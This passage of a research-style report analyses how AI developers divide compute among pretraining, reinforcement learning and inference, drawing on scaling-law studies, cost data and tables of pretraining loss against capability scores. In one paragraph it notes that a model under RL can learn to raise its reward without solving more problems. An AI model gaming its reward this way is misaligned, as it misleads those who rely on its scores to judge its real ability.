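Reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the predicted score from 24% to 43%. In a separate fit, the researchers estimated that the loss could not go below about 0.41, however large the model or its training data, which limits f to about 68%.

The second function rises with the logarithms of T and N. The researchers refitted it four times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. Pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and also increases the gain from further RL, so the total gain cannot be divided cleanly between the two.

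The law predicted left-out runs well. Fitted to 35 runs, it predicted the remaining one with a typical error of 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 when given that run's actual pretraining loss. The researchers also tested the pattern on mathematics, using a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Again, a lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models with more pretraining improved faster. But this test used only one model size and did not estimate the best split of compute for mathematics.

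### The best split

To find the best split, the researchers combined the law with a formula that predicts pretraining loss from model size and data. This let them predict a training plan's score without running it. They considered 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and 260 budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. For each combination of model size and budget, they compared about 400 ways to divide the budget and kept the one with the highest predicted score. They then picked the best model size for each budget.

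The best RL share was about 20% of FLOP at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. A fairly wide range of shares gave scores within half a percentage point of the best, but the whole range moved upwards as the budget grew, so the trend is more reliable than either figure.

RL's share of compute rose faster when model size was fixed. Among the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. A model that small soon gains little from pretraining on more games, so RL becomes the main use for extra compute. A developer that can enlarge its model has another good use for the extra compute.

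At the best split, an extra FLOP improves the score equally in either stage, so the effect of a 1% increase in a stage's compute is proportional to that stage's share. If the best RL share is 20%, a 1% increase in RL compute improves the score a quarter as much as a 1% increase in pretraining compute. If the best share is 28%, it improves the score 39% as much.

### A rising share without a new driver

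The 20% and 28% figures come from one formula with fixed coefficients, so RL's best share rose only because the compute budget grew, without any new method or discovery.

If a lab's budget grows a hundredfold and, as in the chess experiment, its best RL share rises from 20% to 28%, then RL compute grows 140-fold and pretraining compute 90-fold. RL still accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement, if each input's contribution is its marginal return multiplied by its growth on a logarithmic scale. Pretraining contributes more from start to finish, so RL's faster growth doesn't show that it has become the main driver of progress.

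The size of a change in RL's share of compute is more informative than its direction. In the chess experiment, the share rose by eight percentage points while the best model became almost 14 times larger. Some developers' accounts imply a jump from a few per cent to half or more within one model generation. If language models behave at all like the chess models, budget growth alone cannot explain such a jump. Those developers had probably been using too little RL, found better methods, or needed more compute for longer rollouts.

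### RL curves that level off

The chess law assumes that every tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain. That cannot continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of its problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

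R_0 is the model's score before RL, R_C is its score after an amount C of RL compute, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% scores 40% at C_mid. Doubling the compute raises the score to 52%, and doubling it again raises it to 58%. A third doubling adds less than two points.

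The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The researchers first tested individual changes to the training method in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best changes into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. To test the curve, they fitted it to the first half of a run and compared its prediction with the second half. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and the prediction from the first 50,000 was close to the final result.

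Some changes raised the ceiling, while others mainly got the model there sooner.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different loss function (the formula that turns scores into parameter changes) | higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | higher ceiling, 0.61 instead of 0.52 |
| More problems per batch | higher ceiling, slower start |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher ceiling, slower start |
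| A larger model | higher ceiling |
| Generating rollouts continuously while other chips update the model | speed |
| How to average and normalise the scores | speed |
| Dropping problems that the model has nearly mastered | mainly speed |

The distinction is less firm than the table suggests. The ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs. The effect of 32-bit arithmetic is larger than that, so it is clearly real, but smaller differences may not be. Dropping problems the model had already mastered also raised the ceiling in an early test. When the researchers removed components from the finished recipe one at a time, most versions still reached about the same ceiling. 32-bit arithmetic made little difference in those tests, although it helped again on a larger model.

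A lab whose RL is close to its ceiling can therefore either pretrain a larger model, which at first lowers RL's share of compute, or allow longer rollouts, which raises it. In the study, a larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. An outsider who saw RL's share rise could not tell whether RL still had plenty of room to improve or was nearing its ceiling.

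The early part of a run may not show a limit either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and found that a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an S-shaped curve both fitted the results almost perfectly. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. A run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but a run on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. A lab deciding how much RL to do could face the same uncertainty halfway through a run.

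### From small models to frontier labs

In the chess experiments, the best RL share rose by about seven points for each tenfold increase in model size. If that trend continued up to a trillion parameters, the best share would be about 50%. It is probably a coincidence that xAI's launch slide appeared to show the same split for Grok 4.

Applying the law to frontier models would require a very large extrapolation. No stage of training in the chess experiment used much more than 10^20 FLOP, and a frontier run of 10^26 uses about a million times as much. The law's predictions were less accurate even over a much shorter range. When Shen and colleagues predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models, the largest of which was only 3.4 times smaller, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 when they left out any other size. They present the law as a local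 approximation.

The law's form also favours RL at large budgets, because it sets a floor on pretraining loss, which limits the gain from more pretraining, but sets no limit on the gain from RL. If the gain from RL also had a ceiling, the best share of compute for RL might rise for a while and then fall.

This also happens, though for a different reason, in the mathematical model in Patel, Confavreux and colleagues' *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026). Their simulated learner goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL. RL rewards it only when it makes six correct decisions in a row. A learner that gets each decision right half the time succeeds once in 64 attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time succeeds in about half. RL therefore works poorly until earlier training has made the learner fairly good. Longer SFT also raises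 the level that RL eventually reaches, which justifies giving SFT more compute at large budgets. Pretraining takes the largest share throughout, and RL's share first rises and then falls.

The model represents each stage with a single-layer network, so its percentages do not apply to language models. But it shows that a rising RL share is not a general rule. The learner also did better with less SFT and more RL when the worked examples contained more errors. A lab that bought better examples might therefore reduce its RL share even if RL worked as well as before.

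Another problem is that Shen and colleagues counted every FLOP equally, but labs ration GPU-time, and a FLOP of RL takes more of it than a FLOP of pretraining. If the marginal returns stay about the same, a lab should give RL 28% of its GPU-time, which is about 13% of the FLOP at the utilisation rates used earlier.

A commercial model also has to do much more than play chess. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together, and its progress in each subject followed a predictable curve. Results on untrained subjects are less predictable. When Cheng and colleagues gave two models from different developers the same RL on mathematics problems, one improved on many other tasks while the other got worse. The best RL share for a general-purpose model therefore depends on how much its developer values each task, which outsiders usually do not know.

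Finally, the chess experiment counts all of a model's pretraining toward that model's compute, whereas labs often build several models on one base. Suppose a lab plans three equally important models from one base, with separate RL for each. With the returns behind the 28% figure, it should still spend 28% of the total on RL, but divided among the three models. RL would then make up only about 11% of the compute used to train any one of them, counting the base in full.

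### Dividing the RL budget itself

An RL budget also has to cover several kinds of work. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured it by the number of rollouts:

$$\text{rollouts} = \text{problems per batch} \times \text{rollouts per problem} \times \text{updates}$$

A lab with a larger compute budget can have the model attempt each problem more times or update the model more times. In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then leveled off. In one series it leveled off at 512, though the researchers tried up to 2,048. The extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems it could already solve and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones, which it could then learn from. The number of problems per batch mattered much less within a moderate range.

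This experiment leaves out the compute used to score answers, which can be large when another language model does the scoring. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided RL compute into generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring its answers. They trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, holding total FLOP roughly constant. Each token takes almost five times as much compute in the largest model as in the smallest, so a lab that chooses a larger model can run fewer rollouts and updates with the same compute.

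For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best observed share for updates was about 72% when simple rules scored the answers and about 44% when a language model scored the individual steps of the reasoning. Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that this kind of scoring reduces the need for updates, because the scoring model also used part of the budget. It had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it graded.

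The best division also depended on what the researchers measured. Among the runs scored by the 7-billion-parameter model, those with the lower update share earned the most reward in training. The run with the most updates gave the most correct answers on two standard mathematics tests. A separate language model that rated the quality of the reasoning gave its highest rating to a run with an intermediate number of updates. The measures can give different results because a model can learn to increase its reward without solving more problems, or can reach the right answer by poor reasoning.

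These differences were small, with best test accuracies ranging from 69.8% to 71.4% across the five scoring methods that Wilhelm and Kao compared. Each figure came from 500 problems, so chance alone would produce an error of about two points. They repeated few of their runs and trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The experiment gives good reason to ask what a lab is optimising before interpreting its RL budget, but it does not establish a best division of compute for any target.

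### Counting inference as well

The best training split can also depend on how people will use the finished model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models that make several attempts at each problem and succeed if any attempt is correct. They fixed separate budgets for pretraining and inference, then looked for the best combination of model size, training tokens and number of attempts.

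The inference compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt at a problem is enough for ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model or 70 by a 1-billion-parameter model. Each of the smaller model's attempts is less likely to succeed, but training it on more text partly makes up for this. Roberts and colleagues fitted their scaling law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. According to the law, the best models are much smaller and trained on far more text than the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter would suggest. They then trained some models this way, and these did better than conventionally trained ones both before and after supervised fine-tuning.

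In this experiment, planning for more inference changed the best kind of pretraining without changing how much compute pretraining received. A forecaster who saw only how compute was divided would miss this change. Neither law covers all three uses of compute, because Roberts and colleagues did not include RL and Shen and colleagues did not include an inference budget.

The chess models give some indication of how pretraining, RL and inference might interact. Shen and colleagues also measured how often a model solved a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. RL had greatly improved the models' first attempts, but it barely changed this measure for the larger models, and more pretraining often improved it more than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves that it already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that the model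 had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

RL sometimes has a larger effect on repeated attempts than it did in chess. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the proportion of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts often fell after RL, especially in mathematics. But it rose from 34% to 51% on a planning task that the model had rarely solved before. Where RL has as little effect as it did in chess, a lab that expects to make many attempts at each problem should shift compute from RL towards pretraining, provided it can reliably identify the correct attempt.

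## Price and usage data: how much progress comes from inference

Researchers cannot repeat small-model experiments on frontier models, but they can see what companies charge per token, how many tokens a model uses on a task and how well it scores. Several have used these figures to estimate how much recent progress came from letting models write more before they answer. These estimates cover only the inference used to solve tasks, which is part of the inference a lab pays for.

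### Three uses of inference

A lab runs trained models to serve users, to generate rollouts and synthetic data for training, and to do its own research as agents, which work through long tasks using tools such as a code editor. Suppose a lab uses 30 of its 100 chips for serving, 20 for rollouts and synthetic data, 10 for research agents and 40 for everything else. It could truthfully report that 60% of its compute goes to inference or that 70% goes to research, because rollouts, synthetic data and research agents count as both.

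A lab with 100 chips might use 60 for inference, including 30 that serve users. If it adds 20 chips for inference, the inference share rises from 60% to 67%, whether or not the new chips serve users. The share serving users rises from 30% to 42% if the new chips serve users, and falls to 25% if they run other inference.

| Use of inference | Where it usually appears | What growth could mean |
|---|---|---|
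| Serving users | cost of revenue | more customers, or more reasoning per answer |
| Rollouts and synthetic data | research; rollouts also count as RL compute | RL or better data is contributing more |
| Research agents | research, but outside any model's training compute | AI labour is speeding up the search for better algorithms |

For serving, only the second explanation concerns what drives progress, because a lab that doubles its customers needs twice the chips even if its model stays the same.

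The total compute used for rollouts can stay stable while its division among models changes a lot. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs of dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the GPU allocation for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models went from about 25% of the RL workloads in the analysis to 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%. Because the researchers had other uses for the chips, the restriction mainly changed which models received RL and had little effect on the total.

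Research agents are the newest of the three uses and the fastest-growing at OpenAI. In mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, or $235,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is lower because customer prices include profit. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked.

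Researchers' use of coding agents could soon take up a noticeable part of a lab's compute. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the dollar value of the researchers' usage. At that rate, an annual bill of $235 million per thousand researchers would reach $15 billion after six more months. Growth will presumably slow well before then, but even two more doublings would bring the bill to nearly $1 billion.

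If research agents produce better algorithms, models will score higher with the same training compute. An outsider might then credit the algorithms and overlook the inference that helped to find them. OpenAI's data do not show how much inference contributes in this way. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but they also had much more compute.

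### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

Toby Ord's estimate in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts by comparing the slopes of the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement. Each chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute. On the inference chart, o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. On the RL chart, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase.

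The slope for RL is thus roughly half the slope for inference, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to bring the same gain. In general:

$$\text{RL multiple} = (\text{inference multiple})^{\,\text{inference slope}/\text{RL slope}}$$

With a ratio of 2, a gain that takes 100 times more inference takes 10,000 (100²) times more RL, and a gain that takes three times more inference takes about ten times more RL.

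Ord checked this against a later OpenAI chart, which follows o1 and then o3 through their RL training. Accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. In a separate comparison of the finished models, o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, matched its scores with about a third as many tokens, which also fits. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to match its scores on programming and science tests. Ord considers this consistent with another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison cannot confirm the rate.

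RL can also help by making longer answers useful. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model Anthropic probably built it from. The newer model scored 34 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Ord attributes 6 of those points to better answers of the same length, and the other 28 to the model's ability to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. But Anthropic or its customers have to pay for the longer reasoning each time the model uses it.

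Ord concludes from these results that further gains from reasoning models will mostly require more tokens per answer, which raises running costs. When RL used little compute compared with pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL added little to the total cost of training and improved performance as much as tripling the tokens in every answer. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. In late 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before RL scaling stopped being cheap.

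Whether more RL is cheaper than more inference depends on how heavily people use the model. By Ord's exchange rate, increasing RL tenfold is equivalent to tripling the tokens the model uses. If a lab has already spent $100 million on RL for a model, the tenfold increase would cost another $900 million. Tripling the tokens would add twice the original serving bill, so the extra RL is cheaper if that bill would exceed $450 million over the model's lifetime. Anthropic spent up to about $3 billion serving all its models in the first half of 2026, so its most popular models could plausibly pass that threshold. After another tenfold increase in RL, the threshold would be $4.5 billion.

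The figure of 10,000 is much less certain than the finding that inference had the steeper slope. Ord's readings from the o1 charts give a slope ratio of 1.8 before rounding, which would make the RL multiple about 4,300. A ratio of 1.5 would make it 1,000. Epoch AI objects that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without absolute compute figures. It also objects that RL methods have improved since o1 and o3, which could matter more. If a better method doubled the RL slope and left the inference slope unchanged, the two kinds of compute would be equally effective and 100 times more RL would be enough.

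### The falling price of a given score

Ord's argument is about getting better results from a model at the frontier, but the cost of matching an older result has been falling quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold.

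*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. A fall of this size can come from cheaper chips, smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, shorter reasoning or better training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the cost of scoring 75% with o3 on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, at 30 cents per question. At the average rate of decline, the same score would cost about 0.6 cents per question 18 months later.

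This weakens Ord's conclusion about costs more than his conclusion about what drives progress. Customers may pay a lot for a new capability at first and much less a year or two later, but the lab still needed all those tokens to reach it. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be more brittle elsewhere, so the price of comparable practical work may be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

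### Cost compared with human work

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes measuring the cost of running a model on a task as a fraction of what a person would charge to do it. Redwood defines inference scaling as a rise in this fraction. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $3 that would cost $100 from a person, and its successor does an eight-hour job for $24 that would cost $800 from a person. The bill has risen eightfold but the fraction is still 3%, so Redwood attributes the increase to the larger task rather than to inference scaling.

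The original article used invented data to explain this and offered only a suspicion about what had happened in 2025. Redwood Research later tested the idea with data from METR, which times people on tasks and calculates each AI model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. For each model, Redwood selected successful attempts at tasks close to that length and estimated their cost from token counts and prices. Frontier models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and this percentage did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

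Redwood also asked how fast time horizons would have grown if spending on each task were capped at a fixed fraction of the human cost. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether there was no cap, a cap of one quarter or a cap of one thirty-second. Expensive attempts therefore contributed little to the trend. If progress had depended on paying more for each hour of human work replaced, the strictest cap should have slowed it considerably.

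Successful attempts may cost less than typical ones, since models often use many tokens before failing. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, each success costs 6% of the human price instead of 3%. Redwood found that including failures raised the figures for o1 and o3 but did not produce an upward trend. It also had to guess how each run's tokens were split between input and output, which affects the level of the estimates more than the trend.

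### Where Ord and Redwood disagree

In a separate article on the hourly cost of AI agents, Ord also used METR's data and found signs that the cost per hour of human work was rising. Ord took a METR chart of time horizon against the maximum budget per task, found the budget beyond which a model's horizon barely improved, and divided that budget by the horizon. Redwood objects that the budget has to be large enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, because success on those tasks also raises the horizon. For GPT-5, Ord's calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.

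Redwood found that GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times Redwood's medians. METR also used o1's high token prices to approximate the costs of o3 and GPT-5 in the chart, and those two models account for much of the rise that Ord found. Redwood's figures better indicate what a company would pay for tasks that current models can do.

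The disagreement over definitions is harder to settle with data, but it does not affect the o1 charts. Every point on those charts is for the same mathematics exam, and the cost of having a person complete it is the same however long o1 thinks. A hundredfold increase in inference is therefore a hundredfold increase relative to human cost, and counts as inference scaling by both Redwood's definition and Ord's. Inference could have produced much of the gain on a fixed exam in 2024 even if other improvements allowed later models to do longer jobs at the same relative cost. Redwood Research names gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a probable exception to its account of 2025, because labs had learned to use much more inference on each problem.

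Redwood's measure shows how affordable models are more directly than it shows what drives their progress. If a dollar buys three times as much inference, a model can use three times the compute on work that takes a person an hour and still cost 3% as much as the person. The extra inference could be necessary for the improvement even though nobody pays more for it. A stable ratio of model cost to human cost also does not show whether the improvement came from pretraining, RL or better algorithms. At 3%, however, a company could increase inference per task about 30-fold before the model cost as much as a person, so running costs were not yet close to stopping progress on this kind of work.

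### Extra inference beyond the amounts seen in training

Both analyses depend on how far a model can make use of additional inference. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* ("test time" means inference), distinguishes between models that benefit from extra compute only up to the amount they used on a task in training and models that keep improving beyond it. If the longest rollouts in a model's RL run were 100,000 tokens, raising its budget from there to a million tokens would improve its score only if it were the second kind, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

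One very long rollout should not change the classification, since a model would learn little from it. Tillman therefore sets the limit N so that tasks using at most N FLOP each account for 99% of training compute. A model extrapolates if using more than N FLOP on a task still improves its results. Tillman proposes two measures of how well it does so. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. For example, if a model scores 50% at N and 55% at ten times N, where the trend predicts 60%, the slope is 0.5.

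Tillman believes that o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could extrapolate little or not at all, and that labs began to master extrapolation only in the year before the essay appeared in November 2026, perhaps only in some subjects. Extrapolation should be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. Outsiders usually do not know how much compute a lab spent on each task in training, so they can rarely tell which kind of scaling they are seeing.

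With the first kind, more inference also requires more training compute. A lab that wants answers of 10 million tokens to be useful has to train the model on rollouts about that long. For the same number of rollouts, this takes at least 100 times as much generation as rollouts of 100,000 tokens. Rollouts were already getting longer before agents became common. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay notes that the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, while the May 2025 version used 23,000. It suggests that a rollout might need more than a million output tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

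With compute extrapolation, the training budget need not rise in step. Consider two invented models with the same training compute, where only the newer one can extrapolate:

| | Score at 100,000 tokens per task | Score at 10 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 50% |
| Newer model | 52% | 80% |

Moving from the older model on a small budget to the newer one on a large budget gains 30 points. An analyst who first gives the older model more tokens sees no improvement, and then credits all 30 points to the new training. An analyst who first switches models credits 2 points to training and 28 to inference. Neither answer is more correct, because the gain requires both. The lab's accounts would not help either, because they would show the same training compute as before and a larger inference bill, which would suggest that inference produced the whole gain.

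Extrapolation also limits how far Ord's exchange rate applies to newer models. The rate comes mainly from o1 and o3, and at least o1 was probably of the first kind. If RL now teaches models to keep making progress over very long attempts, comparing them at short answer lengths will miss most of what RL contributed. A model's released scores could also understate its abilities, since another company might later spend 100 times as much on a task as the developer did in its tests.

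### How much inference the chips can supply

The world's inference capacity depends heavily on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many output tokens per second all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These chips, the GB200 and GB300, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and that each request produces 1,000 tokens.

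| Input per request | Typical use | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | general questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | long agent sessions | 500 million |

Longer inputs cut the output 40-fold because the chips must first process the input, then reread a stored record of it from memory for every token they generate. A lab that moves from chatbots to agents may therefore need many more chips to produce the same number of tokens, so growth in token counts can greatly understate growth in the compute used for serving.

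Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Available evidence suggests that demand has been growing about tenfold a year, though some of those tokens come from small models. Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, based partly on how heavily engineers at large technology companies use AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to around a million output tokens per employee per day. If demand exceeds supply, labs will have to raise prices, serve smaller models or take chips from research.

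Newer chips have increased the supply of inference faster than the supply of arithmetic. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Epoch AI built a separate index of inference performance because raw FLOP can understate such gains (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a lab's chips had improved at these rates and it had kept half of them on agents and half on training, its agents' output would have grown 4.6-fold and its training FLOP only 2.6-fold, with no change in how it split GPU-time.

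These growth rates also affect which kind of scaling is practical. If they continued, the world's inference capacity would grow a hundredfold in about three years. Once RL can no longer grow by taking a larger share of training, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would take nearly ten years at the 2.6-fold annual rate. But inference per task would grow more slowly than total capacity, because new users and tasks would use some of the added capacity.

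## Measured results: pretraining loss against capability scores

A developer can measure a model's pretraining loss before RL begins. Better data, better methods and larger runs lower this loss, but RL and the long reasoning a model writes before it answers do not. Capability scores rise with improvements in any of these. If a lab's scores rise while its pretraining loss stays the same, most of the gain probably came after pretraining, regardless of how much of the compute went to pretraining. Outsiders can use this comparison to check the compute splits without relying on company accounts or launch slides.

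Forecasters most often measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI.

### OpenAI's losses

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. That code is private, so the models should not have seen it in training. In *GPT 4.5*, an annotated collection of remarks by that model's developers, one of them calls the codebase their best test set and jokes that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

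overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心 reported the losses in the table. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the AECI scores come from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki.

| OpenAI model | Release | Loss | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 0.99 | 118.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 125.8 | – |
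| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.3 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.2 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 146.8 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | 152.0 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | – | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 | – | – |

By the formula Raschka gives, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it assigned the correct next token a probability of about 40%, on geometric average. Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. OpenAI dates its first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

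Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then hardly changed for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5, which was a much larger model. Mowshowitz dates the return of pretraining improvements to GPT-5.3.

### How much of the gain came after pretraining

Two pairs of models give a rough estimate of how much capability scores rise as loss falls. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, ECI rose by 7.2 points while loss fell by 0.08, or about 0.9 points for each 0.01 of loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which was a reasoning model, ECI rose by 8.8 points while loss fell by 0.028, or about 3.2 points for each 0.01.

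The two rates differ by a factor of more than three, but o3's loss was only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, so at either rate pretraining accounts for less than one of the 18 points that o3 gained. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored almost 10 points less.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point on December 4 using the same OpenAI models, and published Anthropic's losses alongside them. 机器之心 reports the values. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

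| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
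| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so the numbers can be compared only within each series. Claude's lower numbers do not mean that it predicts text better than GPT does.

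Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models in eight months, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Anthropic calculated those scores, but Epoch AI's scores for the same models (130.0, 134.1 and 141.6) rose by a similar 11.6 points, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's version of the index.

Post-training still mattered in the 2026 models, after loss began to fall again. Loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but AECI rose by nearly the same amount each time, 4.7 and 4.8 points. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, perhaps because it had received less post-training.

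These results don't isolate the effect of RL, because capability gains at constant pretraining loss can also come from longer reasoning, better tools or training on another model's output. At most, a flat loss shows that larger or better pretraining was not responsible for the gains.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, made the comparison for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Anyone can run these models, so Ivanov could measure all their losses on the same text, adjusted for differences in how the models split it into tokens. The analysis fits a linear formula:

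$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Holding loss constant therefore left about 52% of the pace of progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

By this figure, pretraining plays a much larger role than it did at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Ivanov acknowledges that the figure may not apply to frontier labs. Developers of open-weight models can also train on the output of stronger models, and then some of their gain at constant loss comes from RL that another company paid for.

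### The break in 2026

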